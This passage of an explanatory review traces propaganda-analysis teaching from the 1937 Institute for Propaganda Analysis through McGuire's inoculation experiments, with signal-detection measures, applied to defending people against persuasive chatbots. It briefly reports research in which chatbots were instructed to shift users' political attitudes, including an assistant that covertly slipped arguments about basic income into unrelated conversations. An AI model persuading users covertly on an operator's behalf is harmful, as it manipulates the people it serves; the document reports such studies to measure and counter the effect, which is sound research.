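# What Past Propaganda-Literacy and Prebunking Programs Teach About Defending Against AI Persuasion

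## What do propaganda literacy, prebunking and AI persuasion mean, and how is protection measured?

Propaganda literacy is a loose name for teaching that helps people notice and withstand attempts to influence them. Prebunking, a newer term, means preparing people for misleading messages before they meet them. Educators and psychologists have tried these approaches for almost ninety years, using newsletters, school courses, games, short videos and, recently, chatbots. Most of them were thinking of messages that reach thousands of people in the same form, such as speeches, posters or headlines. A chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each person and answer that person's objections, so it is unclear how much of the older teaching applies to chatbots.

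Suppose an American adult is about to discuss housing policy with such a chatbot, and she rates her support for denser housing in her neighbourhood at 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, and its operators have instructed it to raise her rating. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) put 1,992 people through this kind of conversation. For people who started above 60, the chatbot was instructed to lower their support, and for those between 40 and 60 the direction was chosen at random. After at least three exchanges, everyone answered the same questions again. Before the conversation, some participants, chosen at random, had read a short warning that language models can act on instructions to persuade and may show only one side of an issue.

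A lesson, whether she had it five minutes earlier or years before at school, might teach her to spot a false choice or an appeal to fear. It might give her facts about zoning, so that she notices a wrong figure, or simply tell her what the chatbot is trying to do. It might also get her into the habit of looking a claim up before she repeats it. These abilities are quite different, and the field has several overlapping names for teaching them.

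### The names and where they overlap

Propaganda analysis is the interwar practice of teaching people to identify who is trying to persuade them, how and why. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) argues that people fall for propaganda mainly because they don't recognise it, and lists seven common devices to help them spot it. The Institute defined propaganda as any expression of opinion or action that people deliberately design to influence others towards a chosen end. Because this definition doesn't require falsehood, an accurate leaflet could be propaganda, and so could everything GPT-4.1 tells our participant about housing, even if all of it is true.

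Media literacy is the ability to find, judge and use media messages, and also the teaching meant to build that ability. *Media Literacy Basics* (2026), a leaflet from the National Association for Media Literacy Education (NAMLE), defines it as accessing, analysing and evaluating messages, as well as creating and acting. This is much wider than defence against persuasion and includes, for example, learning to edit a video. The two traditions still overlap in practice. *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (Schiffrin, 2022) says that the journalist Clyde Miller founded the Institute to promote media literacy education. AI literacy is a recent branch of media literacy, and means understanding how AI systems produce answers, including that their operators can instruct them to persuade. The warning in the housing study is a very brief form of AI literacy teaching.

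Prebunking prepares people for a false claim before they meet it, whereas debunking corrects the claim afterwards. A prebunk may consist of facts, a warning or a lesson in technique. Inoculation, named by analogy with a vaccine, is the form of prebunking that combines a warning of coming persuasion with a weakened, refuted example of it. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, distinguishes issue-based inoculation, which deals with particular claims on one subject, such as a rumour about a vaccine, from technique-based inoculation, which deals with a manipulation technique, such as scapegoating, whatever the subject. A warning without a refutation is called forewarning. The housing study's warning is an example, since it answers no argument about housing. A booster is a later reminder or repeat,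 meant to restore protection that has faded.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) point out in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* that many people also use "prebunking" for labels and warnings that lack the core of inoculation. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* classes literacy training as prebunking. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of ways to fight health misinformation, lists media literacy and prebunking separately, both under the heading "boosting". In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford repeats the jibe that inoculation theory lets psychologists rebrand media literacy and publish on it without citing educational research. Because usage varies, a claim that "prebunking works" could refer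 to a two-sentence warning or a semester of classes, so it helps to look at what participants read, watched or played.

AI persuasion means a change in beliefs, attitudes or actions caused by messages that an AI system writes or conversations it holds. In its overt form, the chatbot argues openly about the issue, as in the housing study. In its stealth form, it slips arguments into conversations about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant that could work in a point for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, when a user raised household finances or the economy. A lesson that begins "you are about to talk with a persuasive chatbot" can be shown just before an overt conversation, but nobody knows when to show it if the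 persuasion is hidden.

### Four things a program can claim to change

The simplest claim a program can make is that people recognise a manipulation technique. Researchers test this by showing participants a post and asking whether it is manipulative, or which technique it uses. A second claim is that people get better at judging what is true, which researchers test by asking participants to rate headlines as accurate or inaccurate. A program may also claim to change what people share or do. A fourth claim is that people resist deliberate attempts to change their attitudes, which is what the housing study measures.

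Spotting a technique in a statement doesn't show whether the statement is true. Bruns and colleagues ran a classifier over 7,240 paragraphs about climate change from online news and chose seven techniques to study, including loaded language and the appeal to authority. All seven appeared both in mainstream outlets and in outlets known for misinformation. A phrase like "renowned climate scientists", for example, can introduce a fact or a fabrication. The researchers then added the techniques to true and false climate statements and showed them to 5,121 people in five European countries. On the whole, the techniques lowered agreement, mainly with the true statements. A reader who has learned to distrust every loaded phrase will also distrust a good deal of accurate reporting, and she won't find any technique to spot in a falsehood written in neutral prose.

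People who correctly judge whether a claim is true also do not reliably act on that judgement. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, define a belief as a judgement of how probable it is that something has some property or outcome, and behaviour as an observable action or inaction. They report an average correlation between the two of 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation is higher for beliefs about consequences ("this vaccine has severe side effects"), at 0.30, and lower for beliefs that something exists, such as a conspiracy, at 0.12. They explain this difference by the number of steps a person has to reason through. Someone who thinks drug companies invented a pandemic must still infer that there is no danger, and then that the vaccine is unnecessary,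 before the belief affects whether she gets vaccinated. According to the consensus statement, strong partisans may also share a claim they can see is false because it helps their side.

Attitude change needs a different measure because an attitude is an evaluation, which can't be marked right or wrong. Our participant could accept only accurate statements from the chatbot, share nothing, do nothing, and still move from 25 to 40 because she now gives more weight to rents. A headline test would not detect that change. Orchinik and Rand stress that their political topics have reasonable arguments on both sides, so they score how many points people move on the scale and compare those who saw the warning with those who didn't. The comparison matters more than the raw movement because people who start near one end of a scale may well answer closer to the middle the second time, whatever happens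 in between. Since the chatbot usually argues in that direction, this drift would look like persuasion. It should affect both groups alike, so the difference between them still measures the warning's effect.

Resistance to persuasion is an incomplete measure of protection. Chatbots can also talk people out of conspiracy theories, and someone who has learned to resist every argument will resist the good ones too. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which tests a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training, therefore treats protection as both resistance and discernment. There is an agreed way to measure discernment for headlines, but not for attitudes.

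### Telling judgement from suspicion

If a course ends with a test of twenty false headlines and its graduates call more of them false than other people do, they may have learned to recognize false news, or they may have learned to call everything false. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that a test needs true items as well. They add that true news is far more common than false news, so general distrust does most of its damage by making people doubt true news.

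Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues applied it to news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. In this model, each headline seems more or less false to a reader, who sets a cut-off and calls everything above it false. False headlines seem more false on average than true ones, but the two groups overlap. Training can improve discrimination by reducing the overlap. It can also move the cut-off, which changes the reader's response bias, the general tendency to call items true or false regardless of what they are.

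Let a hit be a false headline that the reader calls false, and a false alarm a true headline that she calls false. The two measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell the groups apart. A hit rate of 99% with 1% false alarms gives a d′ of 4.65, and a perfect score gives infinity, so analysts adjust perfect scores slightly before calculating d′. When c is 0, the reader calls false items true at the same rate as she calls true items false. A positive c means she leans towards calling things true, and a negative c means she leans towards calling them false. Batailler and colleagues count true news called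 true as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so anyone comparing papers has to check what each one counts as a hit.

Now take a reader who, before training, flags 60% of false headlines and 20% of true ones. Her d′ is 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10. Here are two ways in which training might raise her hits to 70%:

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | d′ | c |
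|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| After, more suspicious | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After, better judgement | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

Both courses would score the same on a test with only false headlines. The suspicious reader catches more falsehoods, but she discriminates between true and false headlines no better than before, and if anything slightly worse. In a feed of 1,000 headlines, 50 of them false, she goes from catching 30 falsehoods to 35, and from rejecting 190 true stories to 285. The reader whose judgement improved also catches 35 falsehoods but still rejects 190 true stories.

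The value of c falls in both cases, so a shift in c doesn't by itself mean a program failed. If the reader had reached a d′ of 1.37 with c fixed at 0.29, she would have flagged about 65% of the false headlines and 16% of the true ones. Her d′ measures how well she can tell false headlines from true ones. Two research teams disagree about whether prebunking raises d′ (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*; Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*).

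Many studies use a simpler measure called discernment, which is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. In the example, discernment is the gap between the two percentages. It is 40 points both before training and for the suspicious reader, so it leads to nearly the same conclusion as d′. Discernment can be misleading near the ends of the scale. Ratings of 95% and 55% are also 40 points apart, but their d′ is 1.52. The formula for d′ has a weakness too, because it assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham prefer the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms at many cut-offs and doesn't need that assumption. The same arithmetic works for technique recognition, with manipulative and neutral posts in place of false and true headlines.

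### Four statistical terms

A standardised effect size is a difference divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of people's answers, so studies that use different scales can be compared. The most common version is Cohen's d, which is easy to confuse with d′. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* uses it to pool 67 articles on how people rate news, and finds that participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. It also finds a smaller lean towards scepticism, so the average participant starts a headline test more inclined to doubt true news than to believe false news.

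A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If false alarms go from 20% to 30%, they rise by ten percentage points, which is a relative increase of 50%. The same result can look different in different units. In the basic-income study, one overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers recast one question as a yes-or-no vote, the shift was 21 percentage points.

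An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. Velez and colleagues gave one group an assistant with instructions to argue about basic income, and the average includes the 40% of that group who never saw it mention the subject. If a message reaches 60% of the people assigned to it and moves those it reaches by ten points, the intent-to-treat effect is six points. This is the figure to use when estimating a campaign's effect on a whole population.

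Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses, outcomes and analysis plan before they see the data, so that they cannot pick the most flattering measure afterwards. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) is a preregistration for a re-analysis, and it specified d′ and c as the outcomes before the researchers had finished gathering the studies.

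## What did the Institute for Propaganda Analysis teach, and why did it close?

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, President Woodrow Wilson set up the Committee on Public Information to build support for the war at home. *Teaching about Propaganda* (Hobbs and McGee) puts the Committee's budget at nearly $10 million. Its staff wrote news stories, made posters and films, and sent teaching materials to schools, while 75,000 speakers known as the "Four-Minute Men" talked about the war in theatres and at other gatherings. Many Americans later felt that propaganda had tricked them into supporting the war. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann, drawing on his wartime experience, wrote of the "manufacture of consent".

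Clyde Miller, who founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, regretted helping to send the socialist leader Eugene Debs to prison for a speech against the First World War. Schiffrin's account draws partly on Miller's own recollections. In June 1918 Miller, then a reporter in Cleveland, took down the speech in shorthand and told the federal prosecutor that Debs had broken the Espionage Act. Officials in Washington didn't want to prosecute, but Miller and his newspaper kept pressing until the prosecutor went ahead. Miller testified, and Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison. Miller then spent six months in France, decided that Debs had been right about the war, and came home to lobby for his release.

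By 1937 Miller was teaching at Teachers College, Columbia University's school of education. That March he went to a meeting in Boston called by Edward Filene, a department-store owner who worried that Americans could no longer weigh information for themselves. Miller drafted a proposal for an institute, and Filene offered him $10,000. In the preface to its first bound volume, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) mentions a grant of that amount from Filene's Good Will Fund. Hobbs and McGee say that Filene spent more than $1 million on the institute, which is hard to believe because it was so often short of money. Filene died a month before the institute published the first issue of its monthly bulletin, *Propaganda Analysis*, in October 1937.

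A subscription cost $2 a year. Schiffrin counts 4,000 subscribers by 1938, and her earlier article in the Columbia Journalism Review gives an undated figure of about 10,000. Schools were the main audience. More than 400 high schools, colleges and universities joined an experimental study program in the first year, and the Institute later estimated that a million schoolchildren were using its methods.

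### The seven devices

The second issue, in November 1937, contained the list of devices that made the Institute famous. The Institute said these devices work by appealing to emotion, so that people believe or do things they would reject if they thought calmly. The examples below are the Institute's.

| Device | What the propagandist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Attaches a bad name to a person or idea | A rival hints that Roosevelt is a communist by saying the capital must be "Washington or Moscow" |
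| Glittering generalities | Attaches a word that everyone approves of | A campaign about labour relations speaks of "the right to work" |
| Transfer | Borrows the prestige of something people revere | A cartoonist draws Uncle Sam turning down a budget for unemployment relief |
| Testimonial | Has someone vouch for the product or policy | A smoker says that a Camel gives him a lift when he is tired |
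| Plain folks | Poses as an ordinary person | A candidate pitches hay and goes fishing |
| Card stacking | Omits, distorts or invents facts | Publicity turns an ordinary boxer into a likely world champion |
| Band wagon | Tells people that everyone else is joining | "Don't throw your vote away. Vote for our candidate. He's sure to win." |

*Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) shows that Miller wrote the unsigned article by adapting his lectures. He needed material quickly, and he had already published versions of the list elsewhere. Edgar Dale, an educator on the Institute's board, praised him for explaining complicated fallacies in terms that a fourteen-year-old could understand. Pupils at a high school in the Bronx wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". But a Columbia undergraduate complained that the article read like a school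 freshman's summary of a book by the propaganda scholar Harold Lasswell.

The Institute's best-known use of the list was *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939), a book about Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Detroit whose anti-Semitic radio talks reached an estimated 30 million listeners. In it, the sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee went through his speeches device by device. The Institute marked up speeches this way by putting a tiny icon after each phrase to show which device the speaker was using. The book sold about 30,000 copies.

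One of Coughlin's arguments, which the Institute reported in 1939, shows how this worked. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forgery presented as a record of a Jewish plot to rule the world. Coughlin argued that even if the *Protocols* were not authentic, they were "factual". A pupil using the list could label "factual" a glittering generality, since it expresses approval in place of evidence. She could label the supposed record of Jewish leaders' own words a testimonial, and the use of "Jew" as an accusation name calling. Coughlin also treated the forgery as unimportant, which is card stacking. The other three devices don't obviously apply.

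So she finds four devices in one short argument. But the best reason to reject the argument is that somebody forged the document, and she can't learn that from the list. The Institute saw this difficulty and called card stacking the hardest device to detect, partly because readers often lack the information they need to expose the lie.

### The ABCs and the reader's own history

In December 1937 the bulletin carried a second list, the "ABCs of Propaganda Analysis", which is much less famous and in some ways better. It told readers to:

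- **a**scertain what conflict the message belongs to;
- **b**ehold their own reaction to that conflict;
- **c**oncern themselves with today's propaganda, because old examples are too easy;
- **d**oubt that their opinions are their "very own";
- **e**valuate their own beliefs and where they got them;
- **f**ind the facts before reaching a conclusion;
- **g**uard against "omnibus words", which mean different things to different people.

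Under D, the Institute explained that people take most of their opinions from family, church, region and class, and so tend to trust messages from "our kind of people". Under F, it listed questions to ask about the propagandist: who is he, what does he want, and do his interests match those of most citizens? People could ask these questions without first finding a propaganda device. The woman discussing housing with a chatbot could ask who had instructed it, and why, even if every sentence it wrote was accurate and polite.

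The 1938 volume turned the ABCs into classroom exercises. After three or four meetings, each member of a discussion group wrote a short "intellectual autobiography", listing their political, economic and religious beliefs and where each came from. Two or three members could sit out a debate and note the devices their friends used. At the most heated moment, the leader could stop the argument and call for a minute or two of silence. The Institute recommended these exercises because students who study only other people's propaganda, it said, begin to feel "smug and mentally superior".

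Helen Davis, an English teacher in New York, described lessons that also included a good deal of fact-checking. In 1938 *Scholastic*, a magazine for schools, printed a student's letter titled "In Defense of Hitler". Davis's class checked it for factual errors and prejudice, wrote replies, voted for the best ones and sent them to the magazine. The editors later published their own analysis. Hobbs and McGee suspect, however, that pupils in some other schools only memorised the seven devices for a test.

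They also wonder why teachers remembered the devices and forgot the ABCs. They speculate that local religious and political leaders may have disliked a lesson that asked pupils to examine their own families as a source of propaganda, and that its anti-racism may also have been controversial. Grading may also have mattered, since a teacher can mark a test on seven named devices in a few minutes, but an autobiography has no correct answer.

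Miller took the interest in inherited prejudice further in the Springfield Plan, a curriculum against racial and religious prejudice that schools in Springfield, Massachusetts, introduced in 1939. In one exercise, ninth-graders interviewed foreign-born residents and wrote their biographies. Several large cities adopted similar programs, and Warner Bros. made a film about the plan in 1945. By then the plan was already declining in Springfield, partly because of criticism from the Catholic Church, and it ended there in 1947. Miller claimed that the Institute's teaching could "immunize" students against propaganda that incites racial and religious hatred. Psychologists built a theory on this medical analogy about twenty years later.

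### Whether the lessons worked

The Institute mostly measured demand and reach. In a 1937 survey of 500 teachers, 98% wanted schools to teach a critical study of propaganda. Neither that figure nor the count of a million schoolchildren measures whether pupils who could name all seven devices were any harder to persuade.

Researchers already knew how to test for changes in attitude. For *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, Peterson and Thurstone measured the attitudes of 133 pupils in a small Illinois town towards Germans and war in 1930, then showed them a film twelve days later to see what it changed. The Institute came close to doing something similar. It offered "Survey of Opinion" tests and advised discussion leaders to give their groups a short questionnaire before and after a discussion. This would have been an experiment if the groups had also seen real propaganda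 between the two questionnaires and been compared with a group that had no lessons.

Osborn, a doctoral student at the State University of Iowa, did test the idea directly. His *An experiment in teaching resistance to propaganda* (1939) concluded that people can score high on the usual measures of knowledge and intelligence and still be highly susceptible to propaganda. *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking* (2016) recounts that this result had some influence. In 1937 the National Council for the Social Studies, part of the main American teachers' association, had devoted its yearbook to teaching pupils the propagandist's techniques. Its 1942 yearbook rejected that approach as too narrow, since it had not made students less susceptible. Two contributors, Howard Anderson and Hilda Taba, cited Osborn. Taba also objected that teaching resistance is merely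 negative, because it does little to help students reason towards their own conclusions.

Sproule reports that other experimenters soon also found that knowing the devices did not reliably prevent propaganda from changing attitudes. He cites, among other studies, a 1944 paper by Rex Collier on how propaganda affects people's attitudes after they have examined it critically.

This evidence is thin, and "not reliably" could still mean that the lessons had a small benefit or worked in some classes. But Sproule mentions no experiment with contrary results, and the finding isn't very surprising. A 1936 article by Miller and his assistant, Violet Edwards, gave Roosevelt's promise of "economic security for all" as an example of a glittering generality. A pupil could label the phrase correctly and still want economic security. The Institute had assumed that people who recognised a device would stop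 being moved by it, and the little testing that researchers did in this period doesn't support that assumption.

### Cynicism, truth and politics

One educator wrote in 1939 that, according to teachers who had tried propaganda analysis, students tended to become "cynical and 'smarty'". Two years later the scholar Bruce Smith asked whether the method promoted democracy or just a feeling that no newspaper or politician could be trusted. Miller replied that perhaps two students in fifty became temporarily cynical or defeatist, and that most came out with a stronger belief in democracy. Edwards, who had become the Institute's educational director, had already written that the process by its nature would not produce cynics.

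The critics suspected that the lessons made students quicker to call any passage propaganda, but no better at telling manipulative passages from honest ones. In signal detection terms, this is a shift in response bias without an improvement in discrimination. Checking this would have required testing students on both kinds of passage. Miller and his critics relied on their impressions of classrooms instead, and his figure of two in fifty looks like a guess.

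The objection about truth is harder to answer. Miller and Edwards's example of name calling was Coughlin calling Roosevelt "a liar", and a pupil could label it correctly without knowing whether Roosevelt had lied. The sociologist William Garber argued in 1942 that taking a statement apart doesn't necessarily lead people to understand it. He also thought that teachers who concentrated on verbal tricks would overlook the social conditions that allowed fascists to use them.

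Miller agreed with part of this. He wrote in 1941 that it could be "worse than useless" to detect propaganda and go no further. The Institute repeatedly told readers to also judge whether a piece of propaganda served a socially useful end. But people can lie for a good purpose, so this judgement didn't settle whether the propaganda was true. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944), a discussion pamphlet for American soldiers, drew a clearer distinction by telling readers to ask first whether somebody was trying to influence them, and then whether the claim was true, which they could check by comparing independent reports.

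The Institute's leaders had doubts about the list within months. In early 1938 its president, the psychologist Hadley Cantril, complained that the Institute was wearing the seven devices "to a frazzle". He wanted more reporting on who was behind particular campaigns. The bulletin shifted toward such reporting, and by early 1939 it had largely stopped labelling devices, although the school materials still relied on them.

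Having to choose which real campaigns to investigate made the Institute's claim to neutrality harder to defend. Its charter forbade it to engage in propaganda, and its first issue promised to be objective and to admit mistakes. Bauer (2024), in *Glittering Generalities*, concluded from its letters that this scientific language hid a political program. Filene, a vocal supporter of Roosevelt's New Deal, had told Miller in June 1937 that he would probably give less money if the work was largely "scientific" rather than real propaganda against pressure groups. Miller planned to delay controversial cases for a few months so that "the more conservative readers" would get used to the method first. The historian Charles Beard, a board member, read an early draft, compared it to a Communist party tract, and said the reports should be "as colorless as a telephone book". Bauer takes this as a sign that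 propaganda and its analysis differed mainly in tone.

The Institute's definition of good propaganda supports Bauer more strongly than the private letters do. It called propaganda good if it tended to preserve and extend democracy, which it defined to include the freedom to join organisations that promote better working conditions. Congress had given collective bargaining legal protection only two years earlier, and many employers were still fighting it. An employer's leaflet against unions could therefore fail the Institute's test without anyone checking its facts.

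Critics also noticed that most of the targets were on the right. Miller answered that reactionary propaganda made up at least 90% of what Americans were hearing, but Cantril still urged him in 1939 to analyse some New Deal or Communist material. The Institute published a bulletin on Communist propaganda a month later, despite protests from another board member, the psychologist Leonard Doob. Doob accepted that the Institute needed such an issue for its reputation, but feared it would help politicians who equated anything liberal with Communism. Both Cantril and Doob were therefore weighing how an analysis would look and whom it would help. Miller later said openly that the Institute had been biased in favour of democracy from the start.

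Teachers presented the bulletin as a neutral way to think to pupils from families of all political views, but its standard of judgement took one side in the main domestic argument of the time. Its individual analyses could still be correct. The *Protocols*, for example, are a forgery whatever the politics of the person who points it out.

### The end of publication

The war in Europe made all of this worse. The Institute analysed everybody's propaganda, including Britain's in 1940 and 1941, when many liberals wanted the United States to help Britain against Hitler. The columnist Max Lerner accused it of turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who saw hidden propaganda in every attempt to warn them about the Nazis. Teachers had already complained about cynicism, but Lerner thought the resulting "universal skepticism" also helped Hitler, because people who doubt everything cannot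 decide to act.

The board split over the same issue. Time reported in 1941 that two directors, the economist Paul Douglas and the educator Eduard Lindeman, had resigned because they disliked the trend of the bulletins on war propaganda. Lindeman, a former president of the Institute, wrote in his resignation letter that he fully agreed with Roosevelt's policy of intervention, had "become a partisan", and was no longer useful to the Institute. Miller, by contrast, thought people needed propaganda analysis most in wartime.

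Congress also put pressure on the Institute. In 1938 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Martin Dies, a Texas Democrat, to investigate subversive activities. At first Miller tried to work with it. In May 1939 he offered Dies the Institute's material on American fascist groups and an advance look at its bulletin on Coughlin. By January 1940 the Institute had turned against the committee and published an issue criticising its thin evidence and preoccupation with Communists. In February 1941 a committee official announced that the committee had been investigating the Institute for two years.

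The same month, *Common Sense*, a left-wing, anti-communist magazine, attacked the Institute for hiring an editor who had worked on a newspaper union's journal. The magazine said the journal generally followed the Communist line. William Randolph Hearst's newspapers had been hostile to Miller's circle for years. According to Miller, Hearst told Teachers College that Miller should "lay off" him.

The Institute stopped publishing in the winter of 1941–42 but did not formally cease operations until 1950. The catalogue of the New York Public Library's *Institute for Propaganda Analysis records* gives the 1950 date and describes the organisation as dormant during the war. It dates the bulletin from 1937 to 1941, which seems to leave out a farewell issue of 9 January 1942 that Bauer and Schiffrin both cite.

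In the farewell issue, the directors said that people could easily misunderstand dispassionate analysis during a war, and that opponents of the government could misuse it. They also said that making propaganda, or appearing to, would damage the Institute's standing as a scientific body. Miller disputed this explanation when he saw a draft. He said that subscribers were not renewing and the Institute had no money to continue. The draft appears to have followed a quarrelsome board meeting in late October 1941. The meeting took place about six weeks before Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war, so the Institute was probably already close to stopping.

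The causes are hard to separate. Sproule mainly emphasises the change in liberal opinion about the war, and to a lesser extent social scientists' growing preference for experiments and statistics, for which the seven devices were little use. Schiffrin stresses the attacks on Miller as a supposed Communist sympathiser and the hostility of his dean. Teachers College put Miller on leave in 1943, never took him back, and dismissed him in 1948. These explanations are compatible with Miller's own, since readers who had come to see the bulletin as unpatriotic or left-wing had good reason not to renew. Readers with unexpired subscriptions received *Common Sense* instead, which had called the Institute a "subtle propaganda agency" less than a year before.

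Sproule writes that by 1942 schools had largely stopped asking pupils whose interests lay behind a news source. Pupils instead practised relating premises to conclusions, often in invented, non-political cases. These exercises were much less likely to anger a congressman or a newspaper owner, but they gave pupils no practice in noticing that somebody was trying to persuade them.

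## How is inoculation against persuasion supposed to work?

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis thought people gave in to propaganda because they didn't recognise it. About twenty years later William McGuire, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois, studied why people are bad at defending beliefs that nobody around them questions. The problem had seemed pressing since the Korean War. As the philosopher Dan Williams recounts in the Boston Review, 21 American prisoners refused to come home, and many Americans concluded that the Chinese army had "brainwashed" them. In 1970 *Psychology Today* printed an article by McGuire under the headline "A Vaccine for Brainwash".

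### Why a weak attack might help

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) studied cultural truisms, which are beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear an argument against them, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire assumed that people prefer to avoid counterarguments and that, with truisms, they succeed almost completely. They end up very sure of the belief but, as he put it in a related paper, "unpracticed" in defending it. He compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy but has no resistance to germs.

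If someone takes it for granted that she should brush her teeth, giving her more reasons to do so should have little effect, because she sees no need for them. McGuire therefore proposed exposing people to a weak attack on a belief they take for granted. For example, someone who believes in yearly visits to the doctor might read that they would swamp medical facilities, and realise that her belief is open to objections. Inoculation researchers call this realisation threat. It should motivate her to counterargue, or think of answers to objections and reasons for her own view. The message then answers the objections it raised, a step called refutational preemption. This gives her ready-made answers and shows her how to respond to an attack. It also keeps the attack weak, so that it is less likely to talk her out of the belief.

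If inoculation works only by supplying ready-made answers, it should protect people only against the objections they have seen refuted. If threat also prompts them to look for more arguments, they should cope better with new objections too. Researchers test this by varying the later attack, which repeats the refuted objections in the refutational-same condition and uses new ones in the refutational-different condition.

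### The 1961 experiment

McGuire told 168 psychology students they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability for choosing government officials. In a two-hour session, they read health messages of about 600 words, with five minutes for each, and underlined the main clause in every paragraph. The task made them read closely and helped hide the study's real purpose.

The messages dealt with four truisms: everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, penicillin had been of great benefit, people should brush their teeth after every meal, and people should see a doctor once a year. A supportive message gave two arguments for the belief. A refutational message raised two objections and refuted them. An attack presented two objections at full strength. Each student got a different treatment for each belief, and at the end rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point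 scale. McGuire measured each belief only once, so for any one belief, the scores without an attack come from different students than the scores after an attack.

| What students read before the attack | No attack | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive message | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational message | 12.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
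| Both messages | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

(McGuire's table prints 11.30 where this one has 12.30, but two of the three averages he calculated from that figure require 12.30.)

Without any defence, a single essay attacking a belief lowered it by 2.50 points. Refuting the same objections prevented 2.22 points of that drop. When the essay raised new objections, the refutation prevented almost none of it, which counts against the idea that threat motivates people to find their own arguments. The supportive message raised belief the most before the essay but gave no significant protection. So a program can't judge how well it has protected a belief by asking people right after the lesson how strongly they hold it.

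The last row fits McGuire's account better. Against new objections, the supportive message alone saved 0.60 points and the refutation alone 0.02, but together they saved 1.31. McGuire proposed that the refutation makes people want arguments and the supportive message provides them. However, students in this condition read two defensive messages instead of one, and no group read two supportive ones, so some of the gain could come from the extra reading. McGuire also inferred threat and counterarguing from the pattern of scores rather than measuring them.

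Two earlier studies in the series had found that refutation did protect against new objections. Those studies left two days or a week between the lesson and the attack, whereas in this one the attack followed immediately. McGuire suggested that people need time to gather arguments for a belief they have never had to defend, and that their motivation to gather them eventually fades. This was a reasonable guess, but he made it after seeing the result.

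In half of the defended conditions, the defence came after the attack and worked about as well as when it came first. Belief was 12.31 when the refutational message followed an attack that used the same objections, and 12.16 when it preceded the attack. McGuire had expected the later defence to do better. This experiment does not support the common claim that prebunking works better than debunking.

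McGuire's results also don't show whether inoculation helps people judge what is true. Both the attacks and the defences contained "(purportedly) factual information", and McGuire told the students afterwards that he had prepared the messages strictly as propaganda. A student who resisted the attack on the truism about yearly chest X-rays was defending advice that doctors no longer give to healthy people.

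### Repeating the first study

McGuire's first inoculation study, with Demetrios Papageorgis, appeared in the same year. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 679 students from three Dutch universities. Some students were inoculated with essays that refuted objections to a belief, some read essays that supported the belief, and some read nothing. They all rated their belief, then read a strong attack on it two to seven days later and rated their belief again. On the same 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points in the inoculated group, 2.40 in the group that read supportive essays and 2.22 in the group that read nothing.

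This is good evidence that the basic effect is real, but the effect is smaller than the falls suggest. Inoculated students started slightly lower than those who read nothing, at 12.91 against 13.13, and finished 0.60 points higher, at 11.51 against 10.91. The researchers took the first rating after the essays, so they can't tell whether reading objections had slightly lowered the inoculated students' confidence. They also dropped anyone who scored below 10 at that stage, which would have removed students whose belief the essay had seriously shaken.

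Inoculation clearly beat no treatment at protecting the belief about investment in education. On antibiotics, where the researchers reused McGuire's old texts, the two groups' belief fell by 1.06 and 1.40 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Truisms had also become hard to find. When the team tested the original ones on 56 students, none reached the average score of 13 that the team required of a truism. Most of the beliefs that people now want to protect, such as confidence in vaccines, fall outside McGuire's theory because they face constant public attack.

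### Stretching the theory

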